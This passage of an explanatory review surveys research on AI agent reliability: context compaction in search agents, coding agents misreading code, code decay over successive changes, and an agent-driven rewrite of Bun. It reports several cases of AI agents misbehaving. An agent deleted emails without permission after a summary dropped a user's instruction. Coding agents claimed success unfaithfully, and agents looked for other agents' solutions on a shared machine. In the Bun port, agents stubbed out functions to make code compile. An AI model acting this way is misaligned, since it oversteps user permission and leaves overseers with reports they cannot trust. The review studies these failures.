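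With *sub-agents*, the main agent delegates part of the task to another agent through a tool call. The sub-agent searches and returns only a summary, so the pages it read and its failed searches stay out of the main agent's context.

The table shows how these methods changed Qwen3.5's results on BrowseComp. The paper doesn't list the rate of confident wrong answers for each method, but subtracting the other three outcomes from 100% gives it.

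| Method | Right | Confident and wrong | Inconclusive failure | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 35.0% | 11.6% | 53.4% | 0% | 21.7 |
| Summaries at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 13.0% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Delete all but the last tool result | 44.6% | 19.0% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 40.8 |
| Keep the latest three turns | 43.8% | 18.2% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 40.5 |
| Latest three turns plus summaries | 48.2% | 18.0% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 46.8 |
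| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

Sub-agents raised accuracy by 19 points, but almost a third of the runs ended without an answer. The agents made 2.6 times as many tool calls, so part of the gain probably came from searching more. Xia and colleagues see all these methods as ways of using more computation on each question, because a shorter context leads the agent to keep exploring.

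The best method depended on the model. On BrowseComp, sub-agents raised GLM-5.0's accuracy from 44.6% to 60.0%. They raised GLM-4.7's from 33.8% to 44.0%, but summaries raised it to 49.0%. Across the three benchmarks, sub-agents were the worst of the seven methods tested for GLM-4.7. The researchers suggest that sub-agents suit models that are already good agents, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three models.

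It can also help to let the model decide when to compact its context and what to summarise. In tests by Devoto and colleagues with a limit of 32,000 tokens, this raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score on 90 questions about U.S. government finances from 21% to 56%, compared with automatic summaries. The gains shrank as the limit increased, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than with automatic summaries when the limit was small. (The study comes from NVIDIA, which makes the agent software used in the tests.)

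### Accuracy or calibration

Shortening the context improved accuracy in the search study, but the evidence that it improved calibration is weak. With sub-agents, Qwen3.5's confident wrong answers fell only from 11.6% to 9.2% of runs. With summaries they rose slightly, and with trimming they rose to 18% or 19%. Most of the extra correct answers seem to have come from runs that would otherwise have ended in doubt or without a clear answer.

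A user might care more about the share of confident answers that are wrong, which Rathi and colleagues measured for strongly worded answers. Xia and colleagues don't report how many right answers were uncertain under each method, so the rough estimates in the table treat every right answer as confident.

| Method (BrowseComp) | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 25% | 19% |
| Summaries at 32,000 tokens | 22% | 14% |
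| Trimming, three versions | 27% to 30% | 18% to 24% |
| Sub-agents | 15% | 18% |

By this estimate, sub-agents made Qwen3.5's confident answers more reliable but made little difference to the reliability of GLM-4.7's. Trimming generally did not help. The smaller differences could be due to chance, since each figure comes from five runs of 100 questions. The researchers did not ask the agents for a numerical confidence, so these results can't be used to calculate a calibration error.

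The agents' doubt helped to identify wrong answers. Xia and colleagues ran each question eight times with the full context, discarded the runs that ended in doubt or giving up, and took the most common answer among the rest. This raised Qwen3.5's accuracy on BrowseComp to 62.3%, from 52.7% for a vote among all eight runs. The model that labelled the runs for this test did not see the correct answers, so its labels did not depend on them. A method that makes agents sound surer without making them right more often would remove this warning of errors.

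### Instructions that summaries drop

Summaries tend to lose exact numbers, exceptions and unusual cases first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). They can also lose instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but told it "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the sessions. The summary had left out the instruction in 28 of those 30.

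The test had no sessions in which the agent received the same message with its full context, and some of the deletions may have happened because the agent took "continue" as permission. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so losing the instruction probably caused a large share of them.

In a broader test of several summarising methods, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. That figure probably overstates the loss in current products, because most of the tests used small open models and inserted instructions into long, artificially assembled conversations. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summaries in 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of the users' instructions. The losses depended heavily on the kind of instruction:

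| Instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to do the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues' explanation is that the agent can reread its files to see what it is building, but a rule about what not to touch may exist only in the conversation, so the agent may be unable to recover it.

Test scores may not show that compaction has lost information. Changing how often compaction happened did not measurably affect the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on three sets of long tasks. But one of these tasks came with three rules against cheating, and the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of them. By the tenth summary, the average had risen to 1.93, even though the summarising prompt asked the model to keep constraints. Later summaries are based on earlier ones, so a lost rule doesn't return unless someone restates it.

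The average number of rules missing from each summary also varied by model, with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of the increase over time may therefore have occurred because models that drop more rules wrote more of the later summaries.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept more instructions by storing them separately from the summary. A small model read each user message and copied any lasting instruction to a list, which the software added after the summary. The list kept over 90% of the instructions. When models had to choose between an action that followed the instruction and one that broke it, they chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%.

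### Guesses restated as facts

A summary can also present a guess as a fact. If an agent writes that a supplier "may have" raised its prices and the summary leaves out "may have", the context no longer shows any doubt. *FACTWASH* (2026) cites an experiment in which a hedged remark was stored as a flat statement, and an agent then treated it as a verified fact. The original uncertainty could not lower the agent's confidence after that, even if the agent judged its new context perfectly.

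In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested whether a warning's form affects its chance of surviving compression. Kwon wrote each of 60 claims in two ways, with the doubt either in brackets after the claim or in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: unverified". Claude Haiku 4.5 then had to compress eight notes into 25 words.

| What happened to the claim | Doubt in brackets | Doubt in a labelled field |
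|---|---|---|
| Kept with its doubt | 21% | 44% |
| Kept as a plain fact | 28% | 11% |
| Dropped | 52% | 45% |

Labelled fields also helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, while making the bracketed warning longer helped neither model. Kwon is an independent researcher, and the models that compressed the notes also judged the results, although a separate check that used no model found the same overall advantage for labelled fields. The notes were far shorter than an agent's usual summaries. With looser limits, one model kept the doubt every time in both forms, so ordinary compaction may turn fewer guesses into facts than it did in these tests.

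## How coding agents misread large codebases

A coding agent can misunderstand a *codebase*, the full set of source files that make up a program, even with its whole context intact. Most of the code is divided into *functions*, named pieces that other parts of the program can run, or *call*. To change a function safely, an agent has to find the code that calls it, often in other files. It also has to follow unwritten conventions, such as storing every price in cents, and tell apart functions that look alike but do different jobs.

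Some benchmarks now measure these abilities. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that success at refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) correlated strongly with whether the agent had found every file that needed a change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark that grades whether a fix follows the project's conventions as well as whether it passes tests the agent can't see.

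### A misleading function name

Suppose an online shop's code contains this function:

```python
def apply_discount(price, rate):
    return price * rate
```

The function returns the amount to take off, although its name suggests that it returns the reduced price. For a price of 100 and a rate of 0.2, it returns 20. The code that prints invoices, in another file, subtracts this amount from the price.

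An agent has to add sale prices to the product page. It writes `sale_price = apply_discount(price, rate)`, assuming from the function's name that it returns the reduced price. The function actually returns the amount taken off. The edit still passes the visible test, which uses a 100 item at half price, because the discount and the correct price are both 50. At 20% off, the page would show 20 instead of 80.

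The function is only two lines long, so this mistake doesn't require a long context. The agent could have avoided it by reading the body or by looking at how the invoice code uses the result. Testing a 20% discount would also reveal the mistake, but only if the agent worked out the expected price itself. If it ran the function and copied its output, 20, into the test as the expected price, the test would pass.

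### Searching and running code

Real codebases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why an agent failed, so Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, generated 6,840 tasks from artificial programs whose functions call one another. One kind of task required the model to delete every unused function, and another required it to pass a new value down a chain of calls. The researchers increased four measures of task size, each from 5 to 200.

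| What increases | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Functions to edit | Following calls through the program |
| Functions to leave alone | Finding the relevant code |
| Steps in a calculation that decides which code runs | Working out what the program does when it runs |
| Extra instructions | Satisfying many rules at once |

A solution counted as correct only if every function gave the right output on 50 random inputs and the edit met the task's other rules.

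Eight models worked without tools, reading each program and writing it out again with the changes. Their accuracy fell as the tasks grew in any of the four ways tested. Six agents ran in GitHub Copilot with access to the files, and their accuracy mostly stayed near perfect. GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini were tested both ways. Their accuracy fell without tools but stayed high with them, except when the number of instructions increased. For the other three kinds of increase, GPT-5.4 Mini with tools was more accurate than GPT-5.5 without them at sizes above 100.

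The agents avoided much of the reading by writing short scripts. They searched for names, moved variables automatically, and ran code instead of working out its result themselves. A command that searches 200 functions is no longer than one that searches five, so the model's work can stay about the same as the program grows. Such tools let the model avoid reading a long context but don't make it better at reading one.

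Instructions are harder to handle this way because the model has to turn each rule into an edit. At 200 instructions, every agent except Claude Opus 4.7 lost accuracy. (Some agents had looked for other agents' solutions on the shared machine, but a smaller set of runs in isolated environments gave similar results.)

### Comparing two classes

The agents failed when the researchers gave them a task that was hard to script. Each program had two *classes* (groups of related code) that did nearly the same calculation. The agents had to move all the shared logic into a third class and leave only the real differences in the original two.

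The shared logic could look different in each class. One class might calculate `b = 3 * a` while the other had `x = a + a + a`. A real difference might be a single changed sign. With five lines per class, there are at most 25 pairs of lines to compare, but with 200 lines there are 40,000. The number of lines to move grows much more slowly, so the added difficulty is mostly in understanding the code rather than editing it.

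Agents' accuracy fell sharply as the classes grew from 5 to 200 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 did best and had essentially solved the task at 50 lines, but it had trouble at 200. Many of the models without tools never exceeded 50% accuracy at any size. Balepur and colleagues traced the agents' errors to three difficulties:

- Matching calculations that the two classes broke up or wrote differently. This particularly affected the Gemini agents.
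- Matching variables with different names. All six agents improved most when the researchers stopped renaming the variables.
- Finding the lines that really differed. Accuracy fell as the number of such lines rose from one to three to five.

Telling the agents that exactly one line differed made them much more accurate, which suggests they had trouble determining when to stop searching for shared logic.

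In over 90% of these failures, the agent's code still behaved correctly but left too much duplicated logic in the two original classes, which the scoring counted as failure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents struggle to recognise equivalent code, but weaker evidence that misunderstanding code leads them to break programs.

### Reading and failure in real projects

Balepur and colleagues looked for the same weakness in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub. They correlated success with what the agents did in published runs by six agents. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect negative one.

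| Measure | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Number of calls to read or analyse code | −0.200 |
| Tokens spent on all tools | −0.178 |
| Tokens spent on editing | −0.177 |
| Lines edited | −0.159 |

The number of reading and analysis calls was the best predictor, but all four correlations are weak. Squaring them shows that reading and analysis calls account for about 4% of the variation in success, and lines edited for about 2.5%. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the agents, total tokens predicted failure better than the number of reading and analysis calls did. As with long web searches, that may simply mean that agents work longer on problems they can't solve.

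Scale AI, by contrast, found that more investigation went along with more success. Models running in their developers' own agent software explored, searched and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as much as the same models in generic software, and scored noticeably higher. The two findings are compatible, because agents may read most on the hardest problems and still do better on any given problem if they read more. Neither correlation shows that reading caused the result.

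### Misleading names

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested how much models rely on names by changing the names in short pieces of code without changing what the code did. The new names were either neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var0` or names from unrelated code. The model then had to choose between a description of what the code did and a description of the code the names came from.

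| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did almost as well without meaningful names as with them, so they could work out what the code did. Misleading names still lowered their scores by 20 to 25 points. In another task, GPT-3.5-turbo had to complete a function that measured how far numbers were from their average. After the researchers renamed the function `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted even and odd numbers, although the existing lines calculated an average.

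Names mattered much less when nearby code made the answer clear. In a test with 317 variables, models had to identify what type of data each one held, such as text or a number. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points, and sometimes improved it. The models in these experiments are old and could not run the code. But the agents in the class-merging task, which were much newer and could run code, also did better when variable names matched.

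Misleading names in code lower models' accuracy, but the evidence that they make models more confident in wrong answers is weak. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) had small open models of at most 8 billion parameters predict the output of short programs. The best of them, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was 63.8% accurate with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading ones.

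In a second set of programs, the researchers measured confidence by token probability. They counted a wrong answer as confident if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average for the same model and condition. They then looked for these confident errors where the new names were especially misleading and where the model was unusually uncertain about the names as it wrote.

| Programs with misleading names | Cases | Accuracy | Confident wrong answers |
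|---|---|---|---|
| Low on both measures | 202 | 31.7% | 5.0% |
| Most misleading names | 450 | 33.1% | 6.9% |
| Most uncertainty about names | 450 | 36.0% | 8.4% |
| High on both measures | 80 | 21.3% | 10.0% |

Le and colleagues conclude that misleading names cause confident errors only when both factors are present. But the last row has eight confident errors and the first has ten, so the difference could easily be chance. Misleading names also didn't consistently raise confidence in wrong answers. Compared with meaningless names, they raised it on 24 of 50 problems and lowered it on 26.

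### When repeated attempts agree on the wrong program

A model can also misread the request itself. Some tools try to detect this by having the model write several programs for the same request. If the programs behave the same way, the tools treat that as a sign that the model has understood the request.

Richter and Papadakis (2026) show in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that this assumption often fails. One problem asks for the maximum value in a list of numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time, but the tests expected the largest whole number. The researchers call it *semantic collapse* when all the programs behave the same way on the test inputs, and *detrimental* semantic collapse when they are also all wrong.

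The researchers tested three models on three sets of short programming problems, using both the original descriptions and versions that other researchers had made unclear. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten programs that agreed with each other but were wrong.

| Problem set | Original description | Unclear description |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| MBPP | 11.1% | 23.0% (ambiguous), 32.3% (incomplete), 49.7% (contradictory) |
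| LiveCodeBench | 32.4% | 31.9% |

Agreement can therefore hide a misread specification, as well as the consistent wrong answers to factual questions that Ding found. Not all of these failures are misreadings, though. LiveCodeBench problems are hard, and a model may understand one but keep choosing the same faulty method. When a description contradicts itself, even a careful programmer couldn't know which version the user wanted, so the model's mistake is to choose one without asking.

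Ten samples are also fewer than they may seem. If a different reading has probability ε of appearing in each program, then

probability of missing it in k programs = (1 − ε)ᵏ

A reading that appears 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of appearing in none of ten programs. To detect a reading that appears 1% of the time with 95% confidence, a tool would need about 300 programs. Sampling more programs reduced detrimental collapse for GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP problems, from 19.6% with five programs to 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. In some of the remaining cases, the model may almost never produce the intended reading.

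Asking the user questions helped only when the model's programs disagreed. On the ambiguous MBPP problems, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3% when a simulated user answered its questions, compared with 75.8% on the original descriptions. For 23% of the problems, the first ten programs agreed on a wrong answer, so the model never asked a question.

These problems were short, and the models were not acting as agents. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports a similar pattern in coding agents, which consistently submitted fixes that failed the tests and often repeated the same wrong fix in separate runs.

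### Claims of success and test results

Coding agents also tend to overestimate their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to estimate their probability of success before and after the work. All three agents overestimated their true success rates, which were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. In one example, the estimate was 72% before the agent wrote any code and rose to 78% during the work because the agent seemed to have found the problem.

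Most users see an agent's final report rather than a probability. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) examined 2,157 of these reports and found that failing agents usually stopped early and reported success, while few ran out of time. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built software for laying out web pages. The software passed every public test but got the size of floats (page elements that text flows around) wrong. Only two of the public tests covered floats, while 22 of the hidden tests did.

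Tests that agents write contain the same misunderstandings as their code. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two values in an email command to match a test it had written, although a document in its workspace gave the correct order. Agents also dismissed clear warnings. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's program returned "not a number" where the documentation required 0. The agent accepted the result because the older code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

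*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that, across ten models, 59% of failed first attempts came after the agent's local tests had passed, ranging from 47% to 77% by model. The tests may still be useful, because successful attempts may follow passing tests even more often.

*FeatureArc* (2026) compares agents' results on their own final tests with their results on hidden tests. Within comparable groups of runs, agents passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when their own final tests had passed and 47.9% when those tests had failed. An agent's own test results therefore did little to distinguish correct work from incorrect work, the same weakness as a confidence score with poor discrimination.

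A coding agent's report can be misleading even when the test results in it are true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) identified 235 claims that overstated an agent's success. In one case, an agent had to make sure that database tables kept their indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but its code skipped this step for tables that were already partly converted, which the tests had not covered.

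### The size of the code or the difficulty of the reasoning

For agents with search tools, the controlled evidence suggests that errors come mainly from reasoning. In the clearest test of size, Balepur and colleagues kept the number of functions to edit at 25 and added up to 200 others, which hardly affected the agents. In the class-merging task, by contrast, the agents failed on inputs that averaged only a little over 3,000 tokens by the paper's count. The errors from misleading names and unclear requests also occurred in short programs.

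This doesn't give a percentage for each cause, and it may understate the effect of size. A program with 225 functions is tiny compared with a commercial codebase, and its artificial functions are easy to search for by name. In a real project, the agent may not know what to search for. Scale AI's refactoring results suggest that agents still miss files they need to change, and there are more files to miss in a larger codebase.

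A larger codebase usually requires more reasoning because it contains more callers to check and more functions with similar names. A larger context window would let an agent load all of this code at once, but the agent would still have to work out which parts do the same thing.

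## How code loses consistency over many successive changes

Coding agents also write code that they or other agents will later have to change. A project stays *consistent* when later changes follow earlier decisions, earlier features keep working, and the code implements each rule in only one way. An online shop that calculates tax differently at checkout and on its invoices is inconsistent, even if both pages run without errors.

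Benchmarks of isolated fixes can't detect a loss of consistency, because they reset the code after every task. An agent can pass the test with a clumsy shortcut and never have to build on it. Some newer benchmarks make agents continue from their own code, which shows how faults build up. But they mostly measure correctness and code quality, so they don't show how sure the agents were that their work was right.

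### How one rule becomes two

Suppose an agent builds a shop over several requests:

1. It writes the checkout and applies 20% tax to every product.
2. A new requirement sets the tax on books at 5%, so a single rate no longer works.
3. The agent adds a special case for books inside the checkout function, instead of storing a rate for each kind of product.
4. The next request is for invoices. The agent copies the tax calculation from the checkout, so the rule now exists in two places.
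5. Books become tax-free. The agent changes the rate in the checkout and misses the copy in the invoice code.

A customer now pays 100 for a book and gets an invoice for 105. The old invoice test still passes because it checks for 105. A test that compared the two totals would fail, but nobody had a reason to write one when the rule existed in only one place.

In a test from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 got as far as the fourth step. Its first version of one program used a standard library to read the user's command-line options. By the eighth version, the agent had replaced the library with its own code for seven options. Each option had two nearly identical branches, such as one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`, with no shared function. The main function had grown from 38 lines to 240, and a change to how the program reads options could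 require edits in 14 places.

### Agents extending their own code

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent starts a fresh session with a new specification and the code it has written so far, but it can't see earlier specifications or conversations. The tests are hidden, and the specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the internal design. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files, then adds JavaScript and C++, and finally three more languages. An agent that designs everything around Python at the start will have a lot to rewrite.

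The benchmark has two measures of code quality. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every branch:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

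erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and nine functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 120 and the others have 20 each, so erosion is 120/300, or 40%.

The table shows six of the 15 models. The first three columns give the share of checkpoints at which the agent passed all tests, all tests except those from earlier checkpoints, and only the core tests.

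| Model | All tests | Without earlier tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 21.9% | 56.1% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 76% | 48% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 76% | 51% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 73% | 47% |

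No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. OpenAI's newer model wrote tidier code than its older one, but Anthropic's did not. The scores are low partly because the researchers removed any problem that leading agents could solve in one go. The strict score in the first column also counts an early mistake again at every later checkpoint until the agent fixes it.

Agents did worse as the projects went on. The share of checkpoints where they passed all core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplicated code, where copies of the same rule can diverge.

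Later checkpoints may also be inherently harder. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test agents that were given clean code halfway through, so it's unclear how much of the fall in scores was caused by the agent's own earlier code.

### Comparison with human code

The same researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects. Human code averaged 34% erosion and 19% verbosity, compared with 68% and 44% for the agents' code. Only 18 of the human projects were more verbose than the agents' average. Per step, erosion grew about five times as fast in the agents' code as in the human projects, and verbosity grew nearly seven times as fast.

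The comparison of growth rates is rough because the agents' steps and the human steps aren't equivalent. An agent's step is one new specification for a small program, while a human step is the gap between two of up to 30 changes sampled at random from a project's history, which could be an afternoon or a year. Human code also gets worse fairly often. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human projects with enough data, not far below the agents' 75.5%, although erosion rose in only 53%.

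### What the figures of 80% and 38% compare

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working from clean code with agents working from their own earlier code. It divided parts of the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 *milestones*, each a group of related changes that together add one piece of functionality. In the isolated setting, an agent started every milestone from the project's real code. In the continuous setting, it worked through the milestones in order and kept its own code, including any faults.

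Scores were above 80% in the isolated setting and at most 38.03% in the continuous one. Orlanski and colleagues call these pass rates, but they are averages of a score that combines two quantities:

recall = required tests fixed ÷ required tests

precision = (tests fixed + 1) ÷ (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score heavily penalizes agents that break existing features. An average milestone has about 17 tests to fix and 6,218 that already pass and must keep passing. Suppose an agent fixes all 17 but breaks 51 others, which is less than 1% of the existing tests. Its recall is 100%, its precision is 18/69, or 26%, and its score is 41%. A score of 38% therefore doesn't mean that 62% of the software was broken.

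The last column of the table gives the share of milestones that agents fully completed, with every required test fixed and nothing broken. The 38% figure is not that share.

| Model and agent software | Score | Precision | Recall | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 38.0% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 36.3% | 37.8% | 56.3% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 28.9% | 27.8% | 49.7% | 9.6% |
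| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 24.3% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 13.4% |

The milestones that agents fully completed were mostly early ones. Agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but errors in existing features built up faster than the agents repaired them. Another Claude model reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's changes and attributed about 57% of the failure events to faulty logic. Some of these faults kept later tests from running.

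On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% when it started from clean code and 21.1% when it built on its own code in the continuous setting. The milestones were the same in both settings, so their difficulty does not explain the gap. However, sessions in the continuous setting were also much longer, and the agent's software repeatedly shortened the context during them. The gap therefore combines the effects of inheriting faulty code and of working for longer.

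Some other benchmarks don't require agents to build on their own earlier code. *EvoArena* (2026) describes one with 50 chains of successive changes, where each change starts from the real project's code, so an agent never has to build on its own mistakes. The newest models in the SlopCodeBench and SWE-Milestone results are from the first half of 2026, so the leading models of late 2026 may decline less.

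### Specifications that emerge over a session

Users often work out what they want as a project goes on. In *When the Specification Emerges*, Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested whether this makes the final program match the intended design less closely, a loss they call SLUMP. They had Claude Code and Codex build the method from each of 20 machine-learning papers. In one condition, the agent received the complete paper at the start, and in the other, it received about 60 requests that gradually revealed the design.

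A language model scored 371 parts of the designs from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful), and its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The researchers also measured reuse, meaning what share of the functions and other elements offered by separate modules was used by the code that joined the system together.

| Agent | Design revealed | Average score (0–4) | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | All at once | 3.03 | 30.3% |
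| Claude Code | Gradually | 2.72 | 14.9% |
| Codex | All at once | 3.25 | 28.9% |
| Codex | Gradually | 3.24 | 14.8% |

Codex implemented the individual parts equally well whether or not the design emerged gradually, but both agents reused only about half as much of their earlier work when it did. When new code repeats the job of an existing module instead of using it, one rule can also end up in two places. Some of the drop in reuse may be harmless, because the gradual sessions included ideas the user later abandoned, and a good final system would not use code written for those.

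The two conditions also differed in how clearly they stated the design. Nearly every part of the design could be inferred from the requests, but only about two thirds of the parts were stated explicitly. Claude Code's lower score could therefore come partly from vaguer instructions rather than from losing track of earlier ones.

### Forgotten decisions, ignored requirements and inherited faults

An agent can break an earlier decision because that decision is no longer in its context. SlopCodeBench deliberately starts each session without the earlier specifications, and compaction can have the same effect in a long session. Yan and colleagues tested a remedy called ProjectGuard, which keeps a record of design decisions and existing modules outside the model and gives the agent a summary before each request. With Claude Code, it recovered 90% of the loss and raised the number of fully faithful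 parts from 118 to 181 of 371, so the agent was evidently capable of following more of the design than it had been.

A reminder may help less when the agent has considered the requirement but still doesn't meet it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider a solution that meets a requirement but choose one that doesn't, for a reason they treat as acceptable. In the shop example, an agent might plan to apply the book rate to invoices, then wrongly conclude that invoices never list books and leave the rate out. Repeating the tax rule would not correct that conclusion.

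The third possibility is that the agent inherits poor code. *SpecPath* (2026) offers indirect evidence for this by keeping the code fixed and varying only the conversation. Agents met the final requirements 78.8% of the time when they received them directly and 78.7% when they received them through a history of revisions. Revised requests therefore did no harm on average when the starting code was the same, which suggests that much of the trouble in longer projects comes from the code agents write along the way. (An average can still hide particular histories that mislead an agent.)

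The evidence that poor code causes later problems is much stronger for code with faults than for code that works but is badly organised. Deng and colleagues followed individual failing tests from one milestone to the next. In SlopCodeBench, by contrast, erosion had almost no correlation with success at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and only a weak one with its cost (0.167). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502). Badly organised code may still cause problems over longer periods than these tests cover, but the benchmark doesn't show that it made agents fail.

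### Instruction files and quality prompts

Many developers write standing rules for a project in a file that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. Agents follow these rules unreliably. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), agents broke the tested instruction at least once in 65.7% of runs outside the baseline condition. In those runs, the first lapse typically came in the fourth function the agent wrote, and the agent followed the instruction 55.0% of the time after that.

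The first lapse came so early that a long context is unlikely to be the main cause in many of these runs. The agents also returned to the rule after breaking it, so they hadn't lost it completely. Compliance was more closely related to the number of functions written than to the time or number of turns, which suggests that agents have many chances to miss a rule that applies to every function.

Instructions about quality improve the code but don't stop its decline. Orlanski and colleagues tried one prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, such as very large functions, and another that required a plan before any code. With the list, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21% and its verbosity from 32% to 21%. But the code still generally got worse from one checkpoint to the next, and quality improved over the project only when GPT-5.4 was given the list.

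Tidier code was also no more correct. GPT-5.5 passed all tests at 14.8% of checkpoints with the ordinary prompt, 9.2% with the list and 8.2% with the plan. The drop from 14.8% to 9.2% is 11 checkpoints, so some of it may be due to chance. Still, neither the list nor the plan improved this score for any of the three models tested with all three prompts.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends writing all settled decisions into one specification and restarting the agent from that document. This makes sense when the conversation is the problem, as in the experiments by Laban and colleagues, in which models built on their own premature answers. The guide adds that the 39% loss in those experiments isn't an estimate for coding agents, because the models had no tools or files. A restart leaves faulty code in place unless someone replaces it.

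### Tests and review

Tests can catch a broken feature even if the agent has forgotten the decision behind it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents often fail to notice their own mistakes but recover because error messages and other feedback expose them. Deng and colleagues saw the worst results when agents edited the same files repeatedly without running tests. Agents that tested constantly didn't get the best results, perhaps because they were testing more in response to existing problems.

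Agents do not yet write tests reliably. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested four agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on building checks from written specifications across 291 tasks. Their checks missed a violation 18% to 35% of the time and rejected a correct program 15% to 27% of the time. False alarms can damage consistency too, because an agent that trusts one will change code that was right.

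A separate reviewer might catch what the author's tests miss if the reviewer doesn't share the author's assumptions. The port of Bun, described next, relied heavily on both tests and review.

### The Bun port

Agents have also kept a very large program largely consistent through a complete rewrite. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and wrote it mostly in the language Zig. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude agents translated its 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days while he supervised. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

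The process left few decisions to individual agents:

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide.
2. Agents listed how long each piece of data must stay in memory, and other agents checked the list.
3. Sumner tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.
4. For every change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning.
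5. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

Up to 64 agents worked at once. Sumner read their output for most of the 11 days. When he saw a mistake recur, he changed the instructions rather than correcting the code by hand. At one point, agents made the program compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

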